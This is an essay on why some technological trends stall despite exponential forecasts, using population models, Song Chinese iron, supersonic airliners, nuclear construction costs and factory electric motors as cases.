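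An extended version of Kremer's model assumes that richer people invent more. If land earns a third of output, losing 40 percent of the population raises income per person by about 19 percent. To keep technology advancing at its old pace, the remaining 60 percent must each invent 67 percent more, which happens only if inventiveness rises with the cube of income. That is a steep requirement, so in this model the Black Death probably slowed invention even though it made the survivors richer.

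### Iron in Song China

China under the Song dynasty had the most advanced iron industry of its time. Robert Hartwell (1962), in *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries*, estimated that output rose from 32,500 tons in 998 to 125,000 tons in 1078, or 1.7 percent a year. Britain was still producing less than that in the 1780s. Hartwell found that the industry in the north later declined, after Jurchen armies captured Kaifeng, the capital and the industry's main market, in 1127 and the Mongols invaded in the following century.

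The historian Donald Wagner doubts the figure for 1078, which Hartwell calculated from the iron the government received in taxes and other payments. Wagner objects that officials collected iron under different arrangements in different places, so multiplying the receipts by a single number can't give total output. He accepts that the industry grew greatly. The same problem affects estimates of the decline, because a weakened government would have collected less iron even if the furnaces had kept working.

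Lead pollution provides a partial check on the history of Chinese industry. In East Asia it rose after 1150 and stayed high under the Mongol Yuan dynasty, which opened silver mines in Yunnan, according to *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution*. The study also reports a considerable increase in iron production under the Yuan, so the fall of the Song did not end large-scale metalworking in China. Pollution dropped around 1375, after the Yuan collapsed and the new Ming rulers restricted mining, and the pollution record shows no clear sign of an industrial revolution until after 1950. The evidence is therefore stronger for a long stall in Chinese industry than for any particular peak in the eleventh century.

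### Cardwell's law

The historian Donald Cardwell observed that no society stays at the technological frontier for long. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who named this Cardwell's law in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), later gave it a political explanation. New technology reduces the value of existing skills and equipment, so the people who have them have a reason to block it. Craft guilds, for example, could ban new machines or limit who used them. Past innovations create new groups with something to protect, and eventually these groups become strong enough to stop further innovation.

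Cardwell added that whenever a leading nation slowed, another took over. China's lead in iron passed to Europe, where inventors and craftsmen could move between rival states if one became hostile. World progress can therefore continue even if every leading country stalls, much as Kurzweil argues that computing kept improving when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

That reply works only where societies are in contact. Kremer found that among societies that could not exchange technology, those with smaller populations advanced more slowly, and an isolated society that stalls has nobody to learn from. A change of leader also doesn't guarantee continuous growth, since Kremer's world totals include every society and still show the standstills.

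Population is a poor measure of technology. The world had slightly fewer people in 1400 than in 1200, but Europeans built their first mechanical clocks and cannon in those two centuries. The population figures therefore cannot prove that invention stopped. But discounting them also removes the best numerical evidence that invention accelerated steadily before industry, because no other figures go back that far.

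### The break around 1960

The hyperbola failed soon after von Foerster and his colleagues published it. In Kremer's data, world population growth peaked at 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, then slowed to 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s, while the formula predicted that it would keep rising. The population itself stayed close to the curve for longer, partly because it had been above the curve in 1960, and fell below it only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The gap then widened quickly. The formula gives 26.6 billion people for 2020, when the actual population was just under 8 billion.

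Falling birth rates caused this break, not a plague or world war. As people became richer they had fewer children, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The decline broke the loop in Kremer's simple model, in which higher output leads to more people and more people produce more inventions. He had allowed for such a change in his fuller model. There, population cannot grow fast enough to absorb every gain in output, so income per person slowly rises until families choose to have fewer children. World output kept growing after 1960, but its percentage growth rate stopped rising.

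The United Nations now expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend must break before the date when its curve would reach infinity. Korotayev therefore reads the dates of 2027 and 2029 in the milestone curves as signs of a slowdown in the pace of change, which he thinks began decades ago, as it did for population. Kurzweil instead expects the pace to explode. The milestone lists are too unreliable to date a slowdown, but the population record shows that a pattern can fit nearly two thousand years of data and fail within about fifteen years of its publication.

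## Supersonic passenger flight

Airliners became about five times as fast between 1926 and 1958, and nearly all still fly at about the 1958 speed. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, flew more than twice as fast on a few routes from 1976, but it had no successor when it retired in 2003. Flying passengers faster than sound was expensive. Public opposition and American law shrank the market further, though they probably mattered less than the cost.

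### Airliner speeds since the 1920s

The table lists each aircraft's typical speed by the year of its first flight or first service. The Tri-Motor figure comes from NASA's *Velocity Data Sheet*, and the Super Constellation figure comes from Loftin's *Quest for Performance* (1985).

| Year | Aircraft | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Ford Tri-Motor | 172 |
| 1935 | Douglas DC-3 | 346 |
| 1954 | Lockheed Super Constellation | 533 |
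| 1958 | Boeing 707 | 885 |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | 907 |
| 1976 | Concorde | 2,120 |
| 2015 | Airbus A350 | 902 |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change describes the same pattern in *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*. Propeller aircraft tripled their cruising speed in about twenty years, and the first jets reached about 830 km/h at the end of the 1950s. Most jets flying in the late 1990s averaged about 930 km/h, a rise of less than 0.3 percent a year.

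Until 1958 this history fits Kurzweil's theory well. Loftin explains that by the end of the Second World War, aircraft with propellers and piston engines had reached a plateau, and engineers expected little further improvement. Then the jet engine arrived and speeds rose again. Supersonic airliners were supposed to be the next step.

A forecaster who extrapolated airliner speeds in 1965 would have overestimated those of 2000, when almost all passengers flew at about 900 km/h. An exponential trend from the Tri-Motor to the 707 rises by 5.3 percent a year, doubling every 13.5 years, and reaches about 7,600 km/h in 2000, or seven times the speed of sound at cruising altitude. A more cautious forecaster might have measured the growth up to 1965 instead, because airliners had not become faster since 1958, and predicted about 3,800 km/h. Even a linear trend, which adds the same number of kilometres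 per hour each year, gives 1,800 km/h.

Experts at the time also expected much higher speeds. Test pilots first flew at twice the speed of sound (Mach 2) in 1953 and passed Mach 3 in 1956. Some thirty years after the era of wood-and-fabric aircraft, *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, by the Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg, predicted that supersonic airliners would probably carry most long-haul traffic.

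### Why supersonic flight is expensive

Air ahead of a slow aircraft starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives, because pressure waves travel forward at the speed of sound. A supersonic aircraft outruns these waves and compresses the undisturbed air ahead into shock waves. The engines have to supply the energy that the shock waves carry away. Drag begins to rise even below Mach 1, because air speeds up as it passes over the wing and reaches the speed of sound there first. Ordinary jets therefore cruise at about Mach 0.85.

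Engineers measure the penalty with the lift-to-drag ratio. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so

thrust = weight ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio)

The Super Constellation had a maximum lift-to-drag ratio of 16, while Concorde's was about 7 at Mach 2. An aircraft weighing 100 tonnes needs about 6 tonnes of thrust at a ratio of 16 and about 14 at a ratio of 7. Jet engines turn fuel into motion more efficiently at high speed, which partly offset Concorde's extra drag.

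More drag means more fuel, which the aircraft must also carry. Concorde's full tanks held about 95 tonnes of fuel, just over half its maximum take-off weight of 185 tonnes. Its 100 or so passengers and their luggage weighed about 10 tonnes. A full load of fuel was nearly a tonne per seat, compared with less than 0.4 tonnes on an early Boeing 747, which could also fly farther. Concorde needed roughly three times as much fuel per seat-kilometre as the 747.

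The high fuel load also limited range and cabin size. Concorde could cross the Atlantic but not the Pacific without stopping, and its designers gave it a narrow cabin to reduce drag. Payload made up only about a twentieth of the take-off weight, so a design that came out 5 percent too heavy could lose its entire payload. According to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, ordinary changes during the development of Boeing's supersonic airliner added so much weight and cut its range so far that the company had to start again with a different layout.

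Heat makes even higher speeds harder to reach. At Mach 3, friction and compression heat an aircraft's skin to more than 300°C, too hot for aluminium, so Lockheed built its SR-71 spy plane from titanium, which wore out a drill bit after seventeen holes. Panels welded in summer fell apart until managers traced the weak welds to washing the panels in city water, which contained more chlorine in those months.

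The shock waves also reach the ground as a sonic boom, which follows the aircraft for the whole supersonic flight rather than sounding once as it passes the speed of sound. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* puts the width of the affected strip at 40 to 60 miles for aircraft of the 1960s. The head of American Airlines calculated that one midnight flight from New York to California would wake ten million people.

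Britain and France spent more than £1 billion developing Concorde, several times their first estimate. Manufacturers built 20, including prototypes and test aircraft, but only 14 entered airline service, so development cost more than £70 million for each aircraft in service. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London cost about $8,000. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned when the service began, flew Concorde regularly.

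### Boeing's project, the overland ban and the price of oil

President Kennedy launched the American supersonic airliner programme in 1963, and Boeing won the contract in 1966. The Federal Aviation Administration planned to spend $1.3 billion on two prototypes and recover the money through a royalty on each aircraft sold. Its programme manager expected to break even at 300 sales and make $1 billion at 500. Senator William Proxmire asked why Boeing did not go to a bank if the investment was so good.

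The FAA had already tested public tolerance of sonic booms. For six months in 1964, aircraft made eight booms a day over Oklahoma City. The agency received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 claims for damage. During the trial, the share of people who said they could live with the noise fell from 91 to 73 percent, and the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 percent. The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and environmental groups later joined the campaign.

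The Senate still backed the programme by 58 votes to 22 in 1969. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted against it by 215 to 204, and Congress cut off the money. If six of the opponents had voted for the project, it would have survived that vote.

In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts that the agency said at the time that it objected to the boom, not the speed, but researchers could not yet say how loud a sonic boom people would accept. Oil prices, which had been steady since 1947, roughly quadrupled that winter. Neither supporters nor opponents of Boeing's supersonic project had expected this.

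### Which mattered more

Fear of sonic booms helped to end Boeing's project, but the ban did not, because Congress had cut off the project's funding two years earlier. Higher oil prices hurt Concorde more than other airliners because it used so much fuel, but nobody built a successor even after oil became much cheaper again in the mid-1980s.

The ban on supersonic flight over land did not apply to ocean routes. Concorde could fly most of the way from London to New York, one of the busiest and richest routes in the world, at Mach 2. If the ban had been the main obstacle, other airlines should have wanted supersonic aircraft for such routes, but they did not buy any.

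The Soviet Union had no such ban and little organised opposition. Its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, flew over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but it carried passengers for only seven months in 1977 and 1978. The aircraft was unreliable, so we cannot infer from its failure how a better one would have done.

Armed forces also stopped buying ever-faster aircraft, though they had less reason to worry about fares or noise. In 1959 the Eisenhower administration cut the Mach 3 B-70 bomber programme to a prototype because missiles could do its job. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in the 1960s, rejected a Mach 3 fighter because slower, cheaper ones seemed good enough. Most fighters since have had top speeds below Mach 2.5.

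The best argument for giving law more of the blame is that fewer sales would have raised the fixed cost per aircraft. Under the FAA's plan, 300 sales would have spread the $1.3 billion at about $4.3 million per aircraft. If a ban on overland flight had cut sales to 100, that share would have risen to $13 million. Higher prices would have reduced sales further, leaving less money for a better second generation.

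The cost of supersonic flight still looks like the more important cause. It applied on every route, including those the ban did not cover, and the sonic boom that led to the ban was a fault of the aircraft. The failure was mainly one of design, since engineers could make an airliner fly at Mach 2 but could not make it cheap or quiet.

### New aircraft and rules in 2025 and 2026

Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, flew its small test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound in January 2025. On 10 February it did so without a sonic boom reaching the ground, using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising altitude, which bends shock waves upward. In still air, the shock waves turn back before reaching the ground if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level.

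That condition also limits the aircraft's speed. Sound travels at about 1,220 km/h at sea level and 1,060 km/h at cruising altitude, so the technique works up to about Mach 1.15, though the limit varies with wind and temperature. An airliner using it would fly about a third faster than today's jets but much slower than Concorde.

An executive order of 6 June 2025 told the FAA to repeal the overland ban. The deadline was 3 December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, but the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The proposal would allow supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, 18 times the limit.

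The FAA must also set noise limits for take-off and landing before it can certify a supersonic airliner in the usual way. It hopes to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). In March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to allow boomless flight, but the Senate had not approved it by the end of June, and the ban was still in force in November.

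NASA is trying to make the boom itself quieter. Its X-59 research aircraft has a very long nose and other features that keep separate shock waves from merging into a loud boom. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026). By late October it had reached Mach 1.53, but NASA had not yet measured its noise or flown it over towns to survey residents about the sound, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026). The FAA's proposal would prohibit airliners from making even a softened boom if it exceeded the 0.11-pound limit.

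Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, making it smaller and slower than Concorde. It has not flown. Boom had to design its own engine because no established manufacturer would build one, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again*. Boom first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reports in *Ses hızını aşan yolcu uçaklarını yeniden gökyüzüne çıkaracaklar*.

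Boom plans to start passenger service in 2029, but Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, expects it to take longer. United has a conditional agreement to buy the aircraft. UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* adds that Boom's factory in North Carolina has stood mostly idle since its completion in 2024. The company is also preparing to make gas turbines for AI data centres. Changing the law may help Boom sell aircraft, but the company would still have to pay for an engine.

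### Progress in cost and safety

Critics of Kurzweil often cite Concorde. *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2018) includes it among new forms of transport that never spread widely. One objection is that airlines care about more than speed, and that other measures kept improving.

One such measure multiplies speed by the number of seats. An early 747 with 385 seats at 907 km/h produced about 349,000 seat-kilometres an hour. Concorde, with 100 seats at 2,120 km/h, produced 212,000. The 747 thus produced 65 percent more seat-kilometres an hour, and it used much less fuel per seat. Rosenberg and Thompson found in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* that direct operating cost per passenger-mile fell with each successive aircraft up to the 1970s.

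Airlines even gave up some speed to save money. The Boeing 757, designed to replace the 727, had a maximum cruising speed 49 miles per hour lower. Loftin explains that the lower speed reduced fuel consumption and hardly mattered on short routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimates that the average new airliner of 2014 burned about 45 percent less fuel per passenger-kilometre than its 1968 counterpart. This steady improvement of 1.3 percent a year was much slower than the earlier rise in speed.

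Safety improved much faster. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimate that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk halved about every nine years, an exponential trend that continued through decades in which flight speeds did not increase.

Whether aviation stalled therefore depends on the measure. Flights have become much cheaper and safer since the first jets, but the trip from London to New York is no faster, and Concorde is no longer an option. The forecaster of 1965 was predicting speed, so the forecast of 7,600 km/h was still wrong despite the progress in fuel use and safety.

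## Nuclear power

Unlike supersonic airliners, which failed everywhere, nuclear power stalled in the United States and much of Europe but kept growing in parts of Asia. This allows a comparison between countries that used similar technology. Construction costs multiplied in the United States, rose less in France, and fell in South Korea and China, so American institutions probably caused much of the American increase. But South Korean costs rose slightly after falling for about 25 years, and Chinese costs levelled off after halving.

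### Forecasts and actual construction

American electricity companies ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency then responsible for nuclear power, forecast that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor supplies about 1 GW. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett) puts actual capacity in 1994 at 99 GW, and *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that no new American reactor entered service between 1996 and 2016. The forecast was therefore eight to fifteen times too high.

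According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, official forecasts of American nuclear capacity for 1980 almost quadrupled between 1962 and 1970, then fell 30 percent by 1974. In 1979 the GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, cited expectations of 340 GW by 2000, made before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. Forecasters had therefore cut the lowest 1972 figure by more than half before the accident.

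Planners had also overestimated demand for electricity. A French government commission forecast in 1973 that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but it used about 430. The French association Global Chance notes that in its last reports the commission still forecast 158 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, but France built 66 GW. But weak demand cannot explain all of the American shortfall. Nuclear plants supplied only 21 percent of American electricity in 1993, so if reactors had been cheap enough, utilities could have built many more to replace other power stations.

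Operators learned to get more from existing American reactors even after construction stalled. The average reactor produced 57 percent of its maximum possible output in 1987 and nearly 71 percent in 1992. Annual nuclear generation rose from 610 terawatt-hours in 1993 to around 800 in the years after 2006, with almost no new plants.

### Learning curves

Engineers expected reactors to become cheaper with practice. A learning curve describes this effect: cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If C is the cost of a unit, C₁ the cost of the first unit and x the number produced so far, then

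C = C₁x^(−b)

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, and it equals 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent. If the first unit then costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.

Learning curves are one possible source of exponential trends. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = x₀e^(gt), the formula becomes

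C = C₁x₀^(−b)e^(−bgt)

Cost falls by a constant percentage each year if production grows exponentially and each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by the same percentage. The trend can break if companies stop expanding production or if experience stops reducing cost. Both happened in American nuclear power, where rising costs gave utilities a reason to stop ordering reactors.

Cost guidelines for new reactor designs assume a learning rate of 6 percent, meaning that cost falls by 6 percent with each doubling of capacity. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) compared such assumptions with the history of 107 American plants, using overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. The American learning rate was minus 115 percent, so each doubling multiplied the cost per kilowatt by 2.15. Over three doublings, a 6 percent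 learning rate would lower the cost by 17 percent, while the American rate would make it ten times as high.

A separate analysis covered the four standard designs with more than 8 GW of capacity, because an average across all plants could hide learning within particular designs. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same nominal design still differed in many details, which may have kept builders from learning as much as they expected.

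A negative learning rate does not prove that experience raised costs. Cumulative capacity grew throughout the 1970s, so anything else that made construction more expensive in that decade could also produce a negative rate. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs in seven countries fell before rising in the late 1960s and 1970s. This reversal suggests that something disrupted the industry, though reactors were also becoming larger and more complex.

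### France

Conditions in France were more favourable. The state-owned utility EDF ordered reactors in large batches, managed construction with its own engineers and tried to hold design changes until the next batch. Safety rules were stable. France built 58 reactors of one general type between the early 1970s and 2000, and they came to supply nearly 80 percent of its electricity.

*An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (Grubler, 2009) estimates that costs rose anyway. Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, so he estimated the cost per kilowatt from EDF's total construction spending each year. He assumed that spending on a reactor rises to a peak and then falls, used this pattern and construction dates to estimate how much capacity EDF built each year, and divided the year's spending by that capacity. By his best estimate, the cost per kilowatt rose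 about 3.4-fold, after inflation, between the mid-1970s and the last four reactors. Different assumptions gave increases of 3-fold to 4.2-fold. Average construction time doubled from 63 to 126 months.

Grubler blames the rise in cost on changes of design. France began with a proven American reactor from Westinghouse, then made it larger, replaced American features with French ones and finally introduced a new French model. He thinks improved safety had little to do with the rise, because the main motives for the changes were greater output, more work for French industry and technological prestige. He also suggests a deeper cause, that expanding a technology as large as nuclear power makes the whole system more complex, which cancels out the gains from experience. The published version of the study, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), calls this "negative learning by doing".

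Later data weakened that conclusion. In 2012 France's national auditors published construction costs, which Lina Escobar-Rangel and François Lévêque analysed in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2015). They concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the increase, and found that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type, although larger models still cost more. French builders apparently did learn from repeating a design, but EDF kept introducing new ones.

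### Seven countries

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (not the economist William Nordhaus) argued in 2016 that researchers had relied too much on the United States and France. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in those two countries, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, covering 58 percent of all reactors ever built. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a research institute that favours nuclear power. The institute's summary of the study, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, concludes that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

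The table shows some of their figures, as Pielke reports them, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt. The Japanese row leaves out the first small and very expensive reactors.

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 1,000 (1960s) | Up to nearly 11,000 (completed after 1979) |
| Japan | 1,300–2,400 (started by the late 1970s) | 2,200–5,700 (started from the 1980s to 2004) |
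| South Korea | 3,500 (started in 1972) | 1,690 (started in 1997); 1,760–2,060 (started 2008–2013) |

In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) rejected that paper's conclusion. They wrote that only South Korea, of the seven countries, showed falling costs in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit. They attributed the early American decline partly to demonstration reactors too small to resemble later plants. They also objected to the French auditors' figures, which leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs.

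Their most important objection is that overnight cost excludes interest, which adds up when a plant takes longer to build. According to figures cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of American plants started in the mid-1960s and 65 percent for those started a decade later. Even if overnight cost had not changed, that shift would have raised the total cost by 86 percent.

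Overnight cost is still useful for judging whether builders became more efficient, because it excludes interest charges, and interest rates also depend on inflation and banking. It is a poor guide to whether a utility could afford a reactor. Cost escalation varied enormously among the seven countries, which is hard to explain by technology alone. But costs rose after the 1970s in almost every country studied, so the data do not show that escalation was unusual.

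### Why American plants became expensive

Eash-Gates and colleagues also tried to find out where the extra money went. They used detailed estimates from 1976–1987 for a plant with one standard Westinghouse reactor, and calculated how much each of 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the fuel storage building, contributed to the total increase. Indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the increase. These cover support for construction, such as engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, rather than the plant's parts and the labour to install them.

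The reactor model had not changed, so a more expensive reactor cannot explain most of the increase. In 1988 the Department of Energy's database listed likely causes, including new safety rules, repeated redesign, redone work, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. It did not measure how much each contributed.

To separate some of these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They modelled the direct cost of each material as

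cost = V(p + w/v)

where V is the volume of material, p its price, w the hourly wage and v the volume that a worker installs in an hour. Between 1976 and 1987, v fell by about 50 percent for concrete and 40 percent for steel. At an unchanged wage, this doubles the labour cost of each cubic metre of concrete and raises that of steel by two-thirds.

Productivity fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction as in American construction generally. Interviews with workers suggest this was because skilled workers spent 75 percent of their scheduled hours unproductively, mainly waiting for tools or materials, working in overcrowded areas or getting in the way of other crews. Some of the lost time was due to ordinary bad management. At the two American projects of the 2010s, crews installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than assumed in the industry's cost guidelines.

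Design had a larger effect on costs after 1987. Westinghouse's new AP1000 reactor can cool itself in an emergency through natural air flow, without relying on operators. To let air circulate, engineers separated the steel shell from the concrete around it. Each layer then had to support itself, and the steel became five times as thick. About 80 percent of the increase in the containment building's direct cost between 1976 and 2017 came after 1987.

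Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30 percent of the 1976–2017 increase in the containment building's direct cost to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. The building made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. The estimate also leaves out design changes that engineers made partly for safety, such as the thicker steel shell. Nobody has produced a comparable figure for a whole plant.

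The history of regulation is also inconclusive. Pielke reports that American regulators had 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978, and often applied new requirements to plants already under construction. Reactors unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. But costs were rising before the accident, and Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of American cancellations came before it. St. Lucie-2, a reactor in Florida, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, so a well-run project could still keep costs down in those years.

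Design failure and diffusion barriers are therefore hard to separate here. Changing safety rules were a barrier outside the technology, but regulators tightened them because a reactor accident can contaminate a large area. The rules were also more disruptive because reactors take years to build on site. A new rule can force crews to tear out finished work while the owner pays interest on the delay, whereas a factory that makes a product in a few days can apply the rule to the next batch.

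### South Korea and China

South Korea started by importing large foreign reactors, then standardised on one design in the 1980s. A single utility designs, builds and runs its plants. According to the available figures, overnight cost fell by about half in 25 years. It rose slightly for the larger reactors started after 2008. A scandal over the certification of parts delayed some of these reactors.

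*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have been largely stable since. Chinese companies usually build a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States. Shangwei Liu, the lead author, puts current Chinese costs at $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt in *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, had an overnight cost of about $10,800 per kilowatt, roughly four to five times as much as in China after adjusting for inflation. France's Flamanville 3 cost more than $10,000 per kilowatt, according to a 2025 audit that Liu and colleagues cite in a correction to their article.

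These Chinese figures are not audited. Liu gathered them from news reports, yearbooks and environmental assessments, and subtracted interest at an assumed rate of 3.5 percent. He tried to use final costs rather than early estimates. Hidden subsidies could still make the plants look cheaper than they were, but the subsidies would have to be very large to explain the whole gap with Vogtle.

Costs fell most where Chinese suppliers replaced foreign ones. Some Chinese parts, including tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imports. Stable rules, cheap state finance and steady orders helped suppliers invest. But wages, factory size and subsidies could all explain why local parts were cheaper, and Liu says the data cannot separate them.

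Practice seems to have contributed little to lowering costs. Liu found no statistically significant learning in one of China's two main older reactor designs. The other became cheaper, but its builders were also using more Chinese parts and putting more reactors on each site. Construction firms finished the buildings faster as they gained experience, but equipment installers became slower. The second reactor at a site took about as long to build as the first. Liu adds in *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* (2025) that most savings came in the first few units and that China's newer designs have pushed costs up again.

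### Technology or institutions

China's record is strong evidence that reactors need not become more expensive as countries build more of them. The same Chinese reactor costs about twice as much in Pakistan as in China, so a reactor's cost depends on the suppliers, workers and institutions that build it as well as on its design. The tenfold rise in US reactor costs resulted largely from failures specific to the United States.

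South Korea and China avoided a sustained rise in nuclear costs, but neither achieved a continuing fall like that of solar panels, which kept getting cheaper as factories made more of them. South Korea's reported costs fell for 25 years, but only by about 3 percent a year, and then rose slightly. China's costs halved and then levelled off, despite stable rules, cheap finance and dozens of orders. These modest gains may reflect a limit of the technology, or at least of building each plant on site.

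Nuclear power also lacked the successor that Kurzweil's theory requires. French planners expected about 40 GW of fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, by 2000. France built only one large breeder, the 1.2 GW Superphénix, which failed commercially. Many companies now hope to make small reactors in factories, where learning might be easier, but Liu notes that most of these reactors still exist only on paper.

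The shift to Asia fits Cardwell's observation that when a leading country slows, another takes over. The shift kept the industry growing but did not restore the old trend. The world had 377 GW of nuclear capacity at the end of 2024, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*. That is less than half the lowest American forecast from 1972 for the United States alone.

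### Nuclear construction in 2026

China has the world's largest construction programme and could overtake the United States in nuclear capacity before 2030, according to Nye's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investing in nuclear power for their data centres, and Microsoft wants to buy power from a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island. The IAEA raised its projections for world capacity in 2050 between 2025 and 2026, by 14 percent in its low scenario and 5 percent in its high one, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. Construction would have to speed up greatly to match the more optimistic forecasts. The 2025 high scenario required an average of 26 GW of new capacity a year, compared with 5.9 GW in the preceding five years, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear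 growth projections*.

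## Electric motors in factories

Engineers had reliable electric motors by 1885, but American manufacturing gained little from them until the 1920s, because companies first had to redesign their buildings, machines and jobs. The motors became cheaper to run, whereas high costs held back supersonic airliners and, in many countries, nuclear power.

### From one engine to many motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how a typical factory worked before electricity. One steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. If the main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and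 turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

At first, manufacturers put a large electric motor where the engine had been. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The motor let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some companies divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. This arrangement, called group drive, let managers switch off one department while another kept working. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up at most about 3 percent of the cost of a product, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of total cost.

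The last step, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. It usually cost more to install than group drive. Machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so a shared motor could be fairly small. With unit drive, each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, and the motors' combined capacity was often five to seven times that of a shared motor.

Manufacturers paid the extra because unit drive let them reorganise production. They could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved only a short distance between them. With no shafts overhead, cranes could travel anywhere in the building and skylights could light it. Motors kept machines at a steadier speed than slipping belts did, and a company could add a new wing without rehanging its shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers'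 reports, in which output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Companies with disappointing results had less reason to report them, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

### Why the change took forty years

The table shows Devine's figures for electric motors' share of the horsepower driving factory machinery, along with productivity indexes calculated from his data.

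| Year | Electric share of machine drive | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

These shares include motors that turned old-fashioned shafts. Nobody counted unit drive separately, but Devine concludes from engineering journals and textbooks that it became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

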